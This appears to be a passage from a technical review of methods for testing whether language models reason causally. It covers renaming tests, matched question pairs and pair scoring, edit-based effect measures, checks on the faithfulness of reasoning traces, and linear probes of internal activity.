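In CRASS and e-CARE, replacing the nouns can remove information needed to answer the question. Suppose a question asks what would have happened if a glass had landed on a cushion instead of a stone floor. The answer depends on what glass, cushions and stone are like. Once these are X1, X2 and X3, even a perfect reasoner could only guess from the verbs. The drop in accuracy on such questions shows that the models use causal knowledge, which the questions are meant to test. On e-CARE, the share of right answers that turned wrong rose from 21% when the program replaced at most two nouns to 37% when it replaced eight or more. Yu and Zhou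 interpret this as reliance on familiar words, but lost information would produce the same pattern.

A later experiment in *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) complicates this objection. Yu trained two Qwen2.5 models on original and renamed questions from all three benchmarks, and the drop on CRASS shrank from 34 and 27 points to 5.5 for both. The renamed questions may therefore contain more usable information than they seem to, or the models may have learned clues in the wording of the options. Yu reports the drops for this run but not the accuracies, so worse performance on the original questions could also have contributed to the smaller drop. Asking people to answer the renamed questions would show how much information is left in them, but neither paper does this.

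*Vernier* also shows that the CLadder result is unstable. On 1,000 questions from all three levels, four untrained models lost only 1.0 to 2.2 points, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The drop also varied with the placeholder names. On a set of 200 questions, Qwen2.5-14B lost 1.0 point with "foo" and "bar", 3.5 with X1 and X2, and 8.5 with VAR_A and VAR_B. Some of that spread is noise because the set is small, but a tester who tries only one set of names cannot tell how much of the drop those names caused.

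### Nonsense words in 2023

When Jin and colleagues introduced CLadder in 2023, they compared familiar names with nonsense words such as "zory" and "gwet", and Clarke and colleagues summarise the result as essentially no change. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) reprints the GPT-4 scores from the CLadder study beside its own results for two newer reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. In the third kind of question, an unrelated concept replaces one variable. For example, a question might say that ear shape affects tar in the lungs.

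| Names in the question | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with CausalCoT | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 62.3% | 69.3% | 85.0% | 77.6% |
| Nonsense words | 63.1% | 71.6% | 83.1% | 77.2% |
| One unrelated concept | 60.5% | 70.1% | 84.7% | 79.4% |

These results conflict with Caliper less than they appear to. The GPT-4 scores are averages over all three levels, whereas the 7.6-point drop is only for intervention questions. Averaged over the three levels, the small models' drop in Caliper is 3.3 points, and it is even smaller in the larger sample in *Vernier*.

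CLadder and Caliper also changed the wording in different ways. CLadder's generator wrote the nonsense questions directly, so the sentences are intact and each word refers to the same thing throughout. Caliper used search-and-replace, which did not guarantee intact sentences or consistent word meanings. If broken questions account for part of Caliper's drop, that part would not appear in CLadder's nonsense-word test.

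Familiar names can also help on some questions and hurt on others. A model that relies on knowing that smoking is harmful will be right when a question's invented numbers agree with that and wrong when they don't. If the two kinds of question are about equally common, average accuracy stays about the same even though the names affect many individual answers. Jin and colleagues compared averages for separate sets of questions, so their test could not detect effects that cancel out in this way. GPT-5.2 had opposite results on two questions that differed in little besides their variable names, and an average could hide a difference like that.

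Model size is a less convincing explanation. The five small models scored at or near chance on nonsense-word questions about interventions, while GPT-4 did equally well with nonsense and familiar words. But Caliper's large models, which scored similarly to GPT-4 on the original questions, still lost 6.7 points. Testing one model on both versions of the same questions, all written by CLadder's generator, would settle most of this.

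### Reasoning models

Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 each scored within about two points across the three kinds of names. They answered all 10,112 questions in the published dataset, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. However, the prompt told them to accept answers that go against common sense and took them through the steps of a causal analysis. Vamosi and Forkert added the first instruction because the models had tended to express doubt about their answers in early trials. The result therefore shows that these models can disregard the names when given such instructions, but not whether they would do so without them.

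Yu and Zhou also tested a version of DeepSeek-R1. It lost 3.2 points on CLadder's intervention questions, about half as much as the large models that answered immediately, and 15.7 on CRASS. About a fifth of its replies had no usable answer, so the exact figures are doubtful. The smaller losses still suggest that reasoning before answering reduces a model's dependence on names.

Among newer models, GPT-5.5 with reasoning did about as well on CLadder questions that use nonsense words, and on those that defy common sense, as it did on the others, so it cannot have been relying much on what it knows about smoking or vaccines. A steady score after renaming rules out dependence on names, but a model could achieve it without any causal reasoning, because the rule of comparing the first two probabilities works whatever the variables are called.

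### GSM-Symbolic and the arithmetic precedent

The best-known test of this type is GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems that Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024. They turned 100 word problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested consistently did worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as a sign that language models lacked genuine reasoning.

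Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the original models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder whether or not a model has understood the problem. After allowing for this, the researchers no longer found a significant change in four of the eight. They found just two models whose results had no explanation other than repeating patterns from the training data.

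The reanalysis undermines a general verdict on language models. The other models may still have been affected, since with only 100 underlying problems a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance. The reanalysis also shows the danger of changing names, which are surface features, at the same time as numbers, which change the calculation.

A second set from the same 2024 study, called GSM-NoOp, adds an irrelevant sentence. In an invented example, Ana picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, five of them smaller than average, and the question is how many she has. A model that subtracts the five has used a number just because it appears in the problem. The extra sentence also makes the problem longer, so a fair comparison needs a version with harmless padding. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) includes such controls,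 and in one of them padding lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so length alone seems to do little harm.

Small models still struggle with such tests. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters all scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting sentences to arithmetic problems in Bengali, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on one set fell from 54% to 13%. Models trained to reason did better but still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for someone or something related to the subject of the problem. Bengali probably adds to the difficulty, since models see much less of it in training than English.

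These figures are not a reliable guide to the strongest current models. Language models proved theorems in 2026, which contradicts the 2024 conclusion that they lack genuine mathematical reasoning, although a model that can prove a theorem might still be misled by an irrelevant sentence. The closest evidence on causal questions is the experiment by Dettki, Wu and Rehder, in which random names and irrelevant sentences barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

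## Changing the causal structure while the wording stays the same

A model that answers "no" to every question passes every rewording test because its answers never change. A model that always splits the job-training table by group also passes. It answers +10 points whatever the variables are called, and it would give the same answer if the agency had picked participants by lottery. To catch such models, a tester has to change the causal structure, leave the rest of the question alone, and see whether the answer changes.

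Models often miss small changes that matter. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. One set of edits swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", so that the problem needed a different program. About 46% of the models' programs still passed the tests for the original problem, which suggests that the models had solved the problem they already knew instead of the edited one. Versions that reason before answering were no more likely to adapt. Models also passed about 85% of the time when most of the description was missing, as long as the program's descriptive name remained.

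The true rate of adaptation may be below 54%, because any program that failed the old tests counted as adapted, even if it was simply wrong. LeetCode problems are also unusually easy to recall because they are widely published.

### The job-training table as a matched pair

The two stories about the job-training table make a matched pair. Both versions show the same table and ask by how much the programme changes the chance of finding work. Only one passage differs:

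- *Confounder version:* "Each person's group was settled before the programme began. Caseworkers steered the long-term unemployed towards it, and nothing else affected both who took part and who found work."
- *Mediator version:* "The agency chose participants by lottery and recorded each person's group when the course ended. The course delayed people's job searches, which moved many of them into the long-term group."

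The right answers are +10 and −14 points. Because the answers are numbers, a wrong one often shows what the model did:

| Confounder version | Mediator version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | −14 | The model used the stated structure |
| +10 | +10 | It always compares within groups |
| −14 | −14 | It always compares the totals |
| −14 | +10 | It noticed the change but drew the wrong conclusion |

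A test with only the confounder version cannot distinguish between the first two rows. In CausalPitfalls, Du and colleagues give full marks on Simpson's paradox to a model that names the confounder, describes the subgroups correctly and calls the overall comparison misleading. A model that always splits the table could earn those marks without considering any other structure. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) describes confounding as the most widely discussed structure behind the paradox, so models have probably often seen the advice to split the table.

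A model could still pass the pair by learning that "lottery" means "use the totals". Testers can check for this by adding a sentence to the confounder version about a lottery for places on an unrelated driving course. The right answer is still +10, but a model that reacts to the word will switch to −14. Testers can also add a copy of each version with placeholder names, as in Caliper, to make four questions. To get all four right, a model has to follow the structure and ignore the names. Economics supplies natural pairs, since the same policy can raise an outcome in one setting and lower it in another.

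### Scoring by pairs

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of yes/no questions, and the two questions in each pair have opposite answers. A model that always gives the same answer to both questions in a pair gets 50% of the questions right but none of the pairs. Tossing a coin also gets 50% of the questions right, but 25% of the pairs. Random guessing that favours one answer gets fewer pairs right than tossing a coin. For example, guessing "yes" 80% of the time still gets half the questions right but only 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the pairs.

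Knowing the score on single questions is not enough to work out the score on pairs. A model that gets 70% of the questions right has 140 right answers out of 200, which it could have reached in very different ways:

| Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pairs | 60 pairs | 0 pairs |
| 49 pairs | 42 pairs | 9 pairs |
| 70 pairs | 0 pairs | 30 pairs |

If p is the share of questions answered correctly, the share of pairs with both answers correct lies between 2p − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and p. The middle row shows what to expect if success on one question is independent of success on the other.

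When the correct answers to a pair are opposite, a model gets exactly one right whenever it answers both questions the same way. The number of such pairs therefore shows how often the model failed to react to the change. The model in the top row failed to react in 60 pairs. The model in the bottom row changed its answer in every pair, but got both answers wrong in 30 of them. The total number of correct answers does not show this difference.

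### CausalFlip

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) builds yes/no questions from sets of three events. In one set, the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. One question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no). The paired question asks whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). Other sets form colliders or chains. The chain questions contrast a direct effect with one that runs through the middle event.

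If the answer to the first type of question were always "no", a model could answer correctly from the phrasing alone. Half of the pairs therefore use events with a different causal structure, which reverses the answers. For example, typing practice increases typing speed during a city's budget week, and the budget week causes neither the practice nor the increase in speed. The researchers also wrote the questions in two styles.

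One question from each pair went into the training set and its partner into the test set. A model that remembers "umbrella sales, traffic jams, monsoon: no" and answers by resemblance will get the partner wrong. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 1,000 test questions for each structure:

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on CausalFlip | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
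| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning, then the answer | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning gradually dropped from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

For the last row, the researchers first trained the model on full written reasoning and the answer. They then trained it on less and less of the reasoning, leaving out the first words first, while still training it on the answer. They call this implicit causal reasoning. It clearly beat explicit reasoning only on chains. The differences on the other two structures are small enough to be due to chance.

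Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores of answer-only training to reliance on resemblance. But a model that relied completely on resemblance would copy the training partner's answer and score close to 0%, not the observed 52%. The scores barely differ from those without training, so the model may simply have learned little from the answers. Helpful and misleading patterns may also have cancelled out.

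The large gains from written reasoning may not reflect better reasoning. The training text described the structure behind each answer, for instance that no causal path leads from X to Y and that adjusting for Z closes the back door. Every test question concerned events that had appeared in training with such a description, so the model could have remembered their structure. Keeping whole sets of events out of training would show whether it had learned something more general.

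The researchers also placed the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points with explicit reasoning and 9 points with implicit reasoning:

| | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, with irrelevant text | 69.9% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Implicit, with irrelevant text | 76.9% | 69.2% | 76.8% |

Wang and colleagues interpret the smaller drop as a sign that implicit reasoning depends less on wording. However, the implicit method removes the earliest words from the training target first, which is where the irrelevant passage was. The method may have protected the model from this distraction without making it better at causal reasoning.

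CausalFlip is also a less direct test of causal structure than the job-training pair. The two monsoon questions share a causal graph but ask about different parts of it. They don't state that graph, so answering them requires prior knowledge that monsoons cause traffic jams but umbrella sales don't. CausalFlip therefore mainly tests causal knowledge and whether a model can identify which relation a question is about. The two questions in each pair are in different sets, so the results don't include a score by pairs.

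### Measuring how much each kind of change moves the answer

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, took a different approach and compared how often answers change after two kinds of edit. By "deep structure" they mean whatever in a question's meaning determines the answer, such as the numbers in a multiplication. Most of their questions are not about causes. The word "causal" in their subtitle refers to the effect of an edit on the model's answer. Their method has four steps:

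1. Ask the model all the questions in a dataset and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Make a deep edit to each one. In "What is 50 times 20?", a blank replaces "50", and the question no longer has an answer.
3. Make a surface edit that resembles the deep one as closely as possible. Here a blank replaces "is", and the answer is still 1,000.
4. Ask the edited questions and count how many answers differ from the original ones.

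The two measures are the approximated indirect causal effect (AICE), for surface form, and the approximated direct causal effect (ADCE), for deep structure:

AICE = share of answers that change after the surface edit

ADCE = share of answers that change after the deep edit − AICE

The subtraction is needed because a deep edit also changes the wording. Ideally, the researchers would compare the deep edit with a question that had the same new wording but the old meaning. No such question can exist, so they use the closest surface edit, which is why the names ADCE and AICE both include "approximated". A model that changed its answer after every deep edit and no surface edit would have an ADCE of 1 and an AICE of 0.

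In a preliminary experiment with blanks, Llama 3 70B kept 89% of its right answers after surface edits and only 6% after deep edits. This gives an AICE of 0.11 and an ADCE of 0.94 − 0.11 = 0.83. Llama 3 8B kept 81% and 53%, which gives an AICE of 0.19 and an ADCE of 0.47 − 0.19 = 0.28. The 8B model often repeated its old answer even though an essential part of the question was missing.

Han and colleagues prove that ADCE combines two probabilities, assuming that a surface edit never changes an answer that the deep edit would leave alone:

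- *Sufficiency* is the chance that an answer changed by the deep edit would have survived the surface edit. It equals ADCE divided by the share that change after the deep edit, which is 88% for the 70B model and 60% for the 8B model.
- *Necessity* is the chance that an answer which survived the surface edit would change after the deep one. It equals ADCE divided by 1 − AICE, which is 93% and 35%.

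### Closed and open models

The main experiments covered 12 models and five tasks: two-digit multiplication, school arithmetic, unscrambling words, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and everyday knowledge. The closed models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The open ones were five versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 and three models from Mistral.

ADCE was above zero for most models and rose with accuracy on every task, while a copy of Llama 3 70B with random weights scored zero. The closed models relied more on deep structure than on surface form. The open models were more sensitive to surface form, but this sensitivity fell with size. The comparison is weak evidence about openness itself, because a model's size and general ability also affect the result.

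In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained Llama 3 to identify toxic comments, using data in which mentions of identity groups increasingly coincided with toxicity. On test comments that followed this pattern, accuracy stayed high as the pattern grew stronger, but ADCE fell. The models were relying less on what the comments meant, which accuracy alone did not show.

ADCE's main weakness is that it counts any changed answer, right or wrong. If a model answered +10 to the confounder version of the job-training question and 0 to the mediator version, ADCE would count this as a reaction to deep structure. Scoring by pairs would mark the second answer wrong. A blank is also a crude change, since a model can detect that something is missing without being able to work out the consequences of a different structure.

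The edits for two of the tasks were less well controlled than the blanks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and checked them by answering the edited questions itself, which may have favoured it when it was one of the models tested. Some of the "surface" edits also changed the meaning. For example, "Sarah has a pet. So Sarah has a dog" became "Sarah has a dog. Sarah has a car". The second sentence does not follow from the first in either version, but the inferences are different. The sentence task also started from only 70 questions.

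All 12 models are now obsolete, so the contrast between closed and open models may have changed. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) reports an experiment in which the open model Qwen3.5-27B drew a graph of the causal links that some stated correlations imply, then used it to judge a hypothesis. The model got 93% of 128 questions right with its own graphs and 97% with correct ones. When the researchers substituted graphs in which the hypothesis had the opposite truth value, they found that both the graph and the original correlations influenced the model's answers. Closed models still led on the open-ended "what if" questions of Wang, Du and colleagues, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second of six. Those scores measure the quality of the answers, not how much they depend on surface form.

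### The same evidence for two different questions

In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) kept the wording of a piece of evidence the same and changed what it was supposed to be evidence about. In one example, researchers want to know how smart meters affect electricity use, so they send reminder letters to randomly chosen households and compare those households with the rest. This works only if the letters affect electricity use solely by getting people to install meters. But the letters also contain energy-saving tips, and they reduce use by 4.6% among households that cannot install a meter.

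That result counts against the assumption that the tips had no effect of their own. It is irrelevant to another possible problem, that the letters might have led to pressure on landlords to renovate. The right label is "challenges" for the first question and "wrong target" for the second. In other pairs, the evidence supports a condition for one question but is irrelevant to the other. For example, similar past trends in sixth-grade maths scores support comparing schools on sixth-grade maths, but not on ninth-grade maths.

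There are 49 such pairs. The questions in a pair may differ in population, outcome, time or causal pathway. Two human reviewers who had not seen the official labels both agreed with them on 45 complete pairs.

Kong and Li did not have the models write answers. They recorded the internal activity of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at the end of each prompt, and trained a simple classifier on 144 separate examples to predict the label from it. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it got right among "favours", "challenges" and "wrong target" questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

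| What the prediction used | Balanced accuracy | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity, full prompt | 0.659 | 21 of 49 |
| Internal activity, evidence only | 0.498 | 0 of 49 |
| Internal activity, evidence removed | 0.320 | 0 of 49 |
| The model's highest-scoring answer option | 0.434 | 4 of 49 |

The zero for "evidence only" was inevitable, because both prompts in a pair are then identical. It still shows how misleading the score on single questions can be. A classifier that always told good news from bad, but never chose "wrong target", would have a balanced accuracy of 0.667, slightly above the 0.654 to 0.659 of the three models' classifiers, yet it would get no pairs right.

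The classifiers also got few pairs right given how many single questions they got right. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B got 18 pairs right, the lowest number possible given its results on single questions; the highest was 29. In each of the other 31 pairs, it got one question right and the other wrong. The two Qwen classifiers each got 21 pairs right, when their results on single questions allowed anywhere from 18 to 30.

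Even so, 21 pairs is far more than the four that Qwen2.5 got right with its own preferred answers. Random choice among the four labels would get about three right. The classifier did equally well on types of evidence missing from its training examples. The model's internal activity therefore carries information about which question the evidence addresses, but little of that information affects its answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A classifier applied to the model's internal activity correctly accepted direct causal links even after the researchers had removed the causal verbs, while the accuracy of the model's own yes/no answers fell to about 50%.

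## Inspecting the model's written reasoning and internal activity

A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In the confounder version of the job-training question, it might call the group a mediator, split the table for that reason, and correctly answer "yes" when asked whether the programme raises employment. But a mediator is a reason not to split the table, so the same reasoning would fail in the lottery version. A model can also reason correctly and still get the answer wrong, for example by finding that 50% of people would get jobs with the programme and 40% without it, then subtracting the figures in the wrong order.

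A tester can try to catch such cases by examining the reasoning trace (the steps a model writes before its answer) or the model's internal activity while it processes the question. Outsiders can usually examine internal activity only in models with published weights.

### Checking the steps against the causal calculation

Pearl's *do-calculus* is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain an intervention. One rule allows us to replace do(T) with an ordinary observation of T. It applies if no open path would connect T to the outcome once we deleted the arrows that leave T. In the job-training example, T is taking part, W is finding work and G is the group:

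- *Lottery version.* Every arrow at T leaves it, so nothing connects T to W after the deletion. Therefore P(W | do(T)) = P(W | T), and the raw comparison of −14 points is the effect.
- *Confounder version.* The path T ← G → W survives the deletion, so the replacement is not allowed. Holding G fixed blocks the path, which gives P(W | do(T), G) = P(W | T, G). Another rule gives P(G | do(T)) = P(G), because the programme does not change anyone's group. Together they yield the weighted formula behind the +10.

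The line P(W | do(T)) = P(W | T) in a trace is therefore correct in only one of the two versions, however well the model explains it.

*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, DoVerifier, that automates this kind of check. Given a causal graph, it searches for a series of permitted rewrites that links a model's expression to the reference answer. In one example, a model writes P(F | do(A), do(B), do(C), D) and the reference answer is P(F | do(B)). The two are equal in that graph because A and C do not affect F, and D adds no information once B is set.

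The researchers had four small models write expressions for CLadder questions and marked them in three ways:

| Share marked correct | Identical to the reference | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

Text comparison rejected many correct expressions from the first two models. The GPT-4o column is more worrying because many testers use a language model to grade traces. For the last two models, GPT-4o accepted 22 percentage points fewer answers than text comparison did, so it must have rejected many expressions identical to the reference.

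DoVerifier's result depends on the graph, which the tested model may have drawn itself. If the model leaves out the arrow from G to T, DoVerifier accepts the raw comparison as valid in the confounder version too. A tester should therefore check the graph against the question first. The program also checks a formal expression, not each sentence of the trace. He and colleagues define it for single probabilities, so the weighted sum that gives +10 would need a separate check.

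### Replacing the steps to see whether the answer changes

A valid derivation may still have played no part in producing the answer. To find out, a tester can change the trace and let the model finish from there. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, did this with ten models on arithmetic and logic problems. In one condition, they replaced the model's steps with random reasoning. In another, they kept the steps but added a hint to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. These are some of the accuracies:

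| | Own steps | Random steps | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, three-digit multiplication | 82% | 4% | 85% |
| GPT-4, nine-digit addition | 99.8% | 99.4% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1, three-digit multiplication | 99% | 65% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1, nine-digit addition | 99.6% | 28% | 98% |

GPT-4's answers depended almost entirely on its written steps in multiplication but hardly at all in addition, although a reader would have found the two sets of steps equally convincing.

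Fu and colleagues sorted the results into four patterns, according to which changes had a statistically significant effect:

- *Chain:* the steps affect the answer and the hint does not. This is the pattern they consider ideal.
- *Common cause:* the hint affects the answer and the steps do not, which suggests that the trace justifies an answer the model already had.
- *Full connection:* both affect the answer.
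- *Isolation:* neither does, as when a model has memorised the answer.

Five ordinary models showed the chain in 9 of 30 combinations of model and task (30%), and five reasoning models showed it in 19 of 30 (63%). Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, each showed the chain in five of six tasks. The other three, which were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, each showed it in three of six, no more than the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

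The sorting is cruder than it looks from these figures, because it depends on statistical significance. For DeepSeek-R1 on addition, the hint lowered accuracy by only 1.8%, but this was significant, so the pattern counted as a full connection rather than a chain. For GPT-4 on a logic test called FOLIO, random steps lowered accuracy by 7.1%, but this was not significant, so the pattern counted as isolation. The addition test had 500 questions and FOLIO had 204, so a smaller effect could be significant on the addition test.

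The design also misses cases where a hint changes the answer by changing the steps the model writes. Fu and colleagues held the steps fixed when they added the hint, so a model that would have written different steps to suit the hint could still show the ideal chain. To catch this, a tester should also add the hint before the model writes anything.

Their method is easy to apply to causal questions, although their own tasks were not causal. Suppose a trace on the confounder version lists the four employment rates correctly, and a tester changes the rate for recently unemployed participants from 70% to 80%. If the model relies on the trace, its answer should rise from +10 to +15. If it corrects the figure to the 70% given in the question and answers +10, it has checked the trace against the question. If it answers +10 without correcting the figure, that suggests the answer did not come from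 the edited steps.

### Corrupted steps and model size

Larger models are better at recovering from a bad step. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the start of a solution to a school arithmetic problem and asked them to finish it. The start was either correct or corrupted in one of five ways, with 100 problems for each. A wrong calculation did the most damage:

| | Correct start | Start with a wrong calculation |
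|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, the supplied solution added 42 and 14 buttons and got 54. GPT-4o mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out a wrong subtraction, corrected it and got the right answer. Mistral Large redid the same subtraction correctly without saying which figure had been wrong.

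The other corruptions did less harm. Switching units partway through lowered scores by an average of 9 points, though some questions did not specify a unit, so an answer in seconds instead of minutes may have been reasonable. A false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered scores by 3 points, and missing steps lowered them by 2. Irrelevant extra steps lowered them by less than half a point, but in an example that Aravindan and Kejriwal print, the padded solution already contains the final answer.

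The researchers count a right answer after a corrupted step as robustness. By Fu and colleagues' measure, a model whose answers survive random steps is not using its trace. Either reading can be correct, and the text after the corruption helps to decide between them. When Gemini 3 Flash corrected the subtraction in writing, its answer still followed from the trace as a whole. If a model continued from 54 buttons and then answered 28, the answer must have come from outside the trace.

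Someone else's half-finished solution also differs from a model's own trace. A small model may have copied the wrong sum because the prompt asked it to continue the solution, and it might not have made that mistake if it had solved the problem from the start.

### Why a convincing trace is weak evidence

Models learn from many worked solutions, so they can produce the usual wording of a derivation whether or not it fits the case. "After adjusting for the confounder, the effect is positive" sounds equally competent in both job-training stories. A reader who checks only that each sentence follows from the last will miss a false premise at the start.

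A good explanation can also come after the fact. The people in Studdiford and Lupyan's study wrote justifications for their mistakes, and models can do the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which reviews methods for explaining AI systems, cites several studies in which models' written explanations did not reflect how they had reached their answers. Many plausible explanations fit the same behaviour, so a reader cannot tell from the explanation alone how the model reached its answer.

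Traces are still useful. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, as three-digit multiplication apparently was for GPT-4, its solution must depend partly on the steps it writes. A tester can also use a specific error in a trace to choose which matched pair to try next.

### What a linear probe measures

Each layer of a language model represents every position in the text as a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total is above some threshold. Researchers choose the weights using questions with known labels, without changing the model, then test the probe on other questions. If the probe does well, the list of numbers contains information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

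*Causal Tongue-Tie* applies such probes to CLadder questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, for example a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The researchers trained each probe on questions that agree with common sense and tested it on 80 that do not. They read the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes were right 97% to 100% of the time, while the models' own yes/no answers were right 35% to 53%. Larger models answered little more accurately than small ones.

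The paper's explanation is that the models represent the answer the evidence supports but revert to common sense when they have to say "yes" or "no". Some of its other results don't fit this explanation well. A model that always followed common sense would have scored close to zero, not 50%, on the questions where the correct answer conflicted with common sense. Two of the models answered "yes" to everything. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50% on the conflicting questions and only 54% on those that agreed with common sense, so the conflict cannot be the main reason for its errors.

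The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. The researchers paired each question about whether one thing causes another with its reverse, and trained the probe to tell the two directions apart. They acknowledge that this label is partly confounded with the question's format, so a probe might succeed by detecting a surface feature, such as which variable the question names first. Two other results also suggest that the probe relied on surface features. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe was already 99% accurate on the commonsense questions at layer 4 of 28, which is early for the model to have drawn a conclusion from the evidence. And when the researchers reworded the questions in five ways, probes trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on the others.

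The researchers also wrote six controlled sets of 24 questions to separate direct causes from mere association. Some described a common cause, some only a correlation, and some used the word "cause" contrary to the evidence. The probe for Qwen2.5-14B got every question right, but so did the model when it answered yes or no. The best-controlled test therefore shows no gap between the model's internal representations and its answers.

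Better evidence for the paper's view comes from changing the answer format, which requires no probe. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 99% of the time when it had to choose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. The choice is easier because it rules out the possibility that neither causes the other. The correct option was also always A, but a preference for A can't fully explain the result, because the model scored below 40% in another version where A meant "yes" and was again always correct. A tester who used only yes/no questions would have underestimated what this model could extract from the text.

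### Controls for probes

Two objections apply to any probe. It may learn the task itself, so that its success reflects its own training rather than the model's processing, or it may detect information that the model never uses.

Researchers can test the first objection by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. *Causal Tongue-Tie* did this by giving each cause–effect pair a random label, and the probes averaged 64% to 69% accuracy. They could beat 50% by memorising, since 13 of the 31 pairs appeared in both the training and the test questions. Probes trained on the real labels scored about 30 points higher, so memorising pairs does not explain their success. But this control cannot rule out a cue such as word order, because the cue correlates with the real labels and not with the random ones.

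A stricter check is to train probes on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The equivalent for a language model is a copy with the same architecture and random weights. If a probe does as well on the copy, the model's training did not produce the information. The comparison gives a p-value:

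p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for probes that used BERT's internal activity to judge whether film reviews were positive. The probes clearly beat guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Words such as "dreadful" indicate the verdict, and enough of that information survives the random layers for a probe to detect it. When probes identified parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers beat the probes on the random copies. *Causal Tongue-Tie* does not include this control, which would help to show how much of its 97% result comes from the text of the question.

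### Intervening on the activity

To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change its activity and observe the answer, as Studdiford and Lupyan did when they switched off attention heads. *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports three such experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, all in its last layer:

- *Removing a direction.* The researchers removed one component of the activity, which they had derived from the differences between questions and their reversed partners. This eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two. Removing a random component had almost no effect.
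- *Shifting the activity.* Moving the activity along the same direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.
- *Transplanting the activity.* For 42 questions the model got wrong, they replaced all the activity at the final position with that from a commonsense question it had got right. It then answered 24 of the 42 correctly, compared with 13 when the activity came from a random question.

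The removal result is unsurprising, since taking out the main difference between two questions should make the model respond to them alike. The transplant shows little about what information the model had, because it was made after the last layer. The only step left at that point is to convert the activity into a word, so the model gives the answer to the question that supplied the activity. The 24 successes are the cases where that answer was also right for the other question. A better test would be a transplant in an earlier layer, from a version of the same question with a different causal structure.

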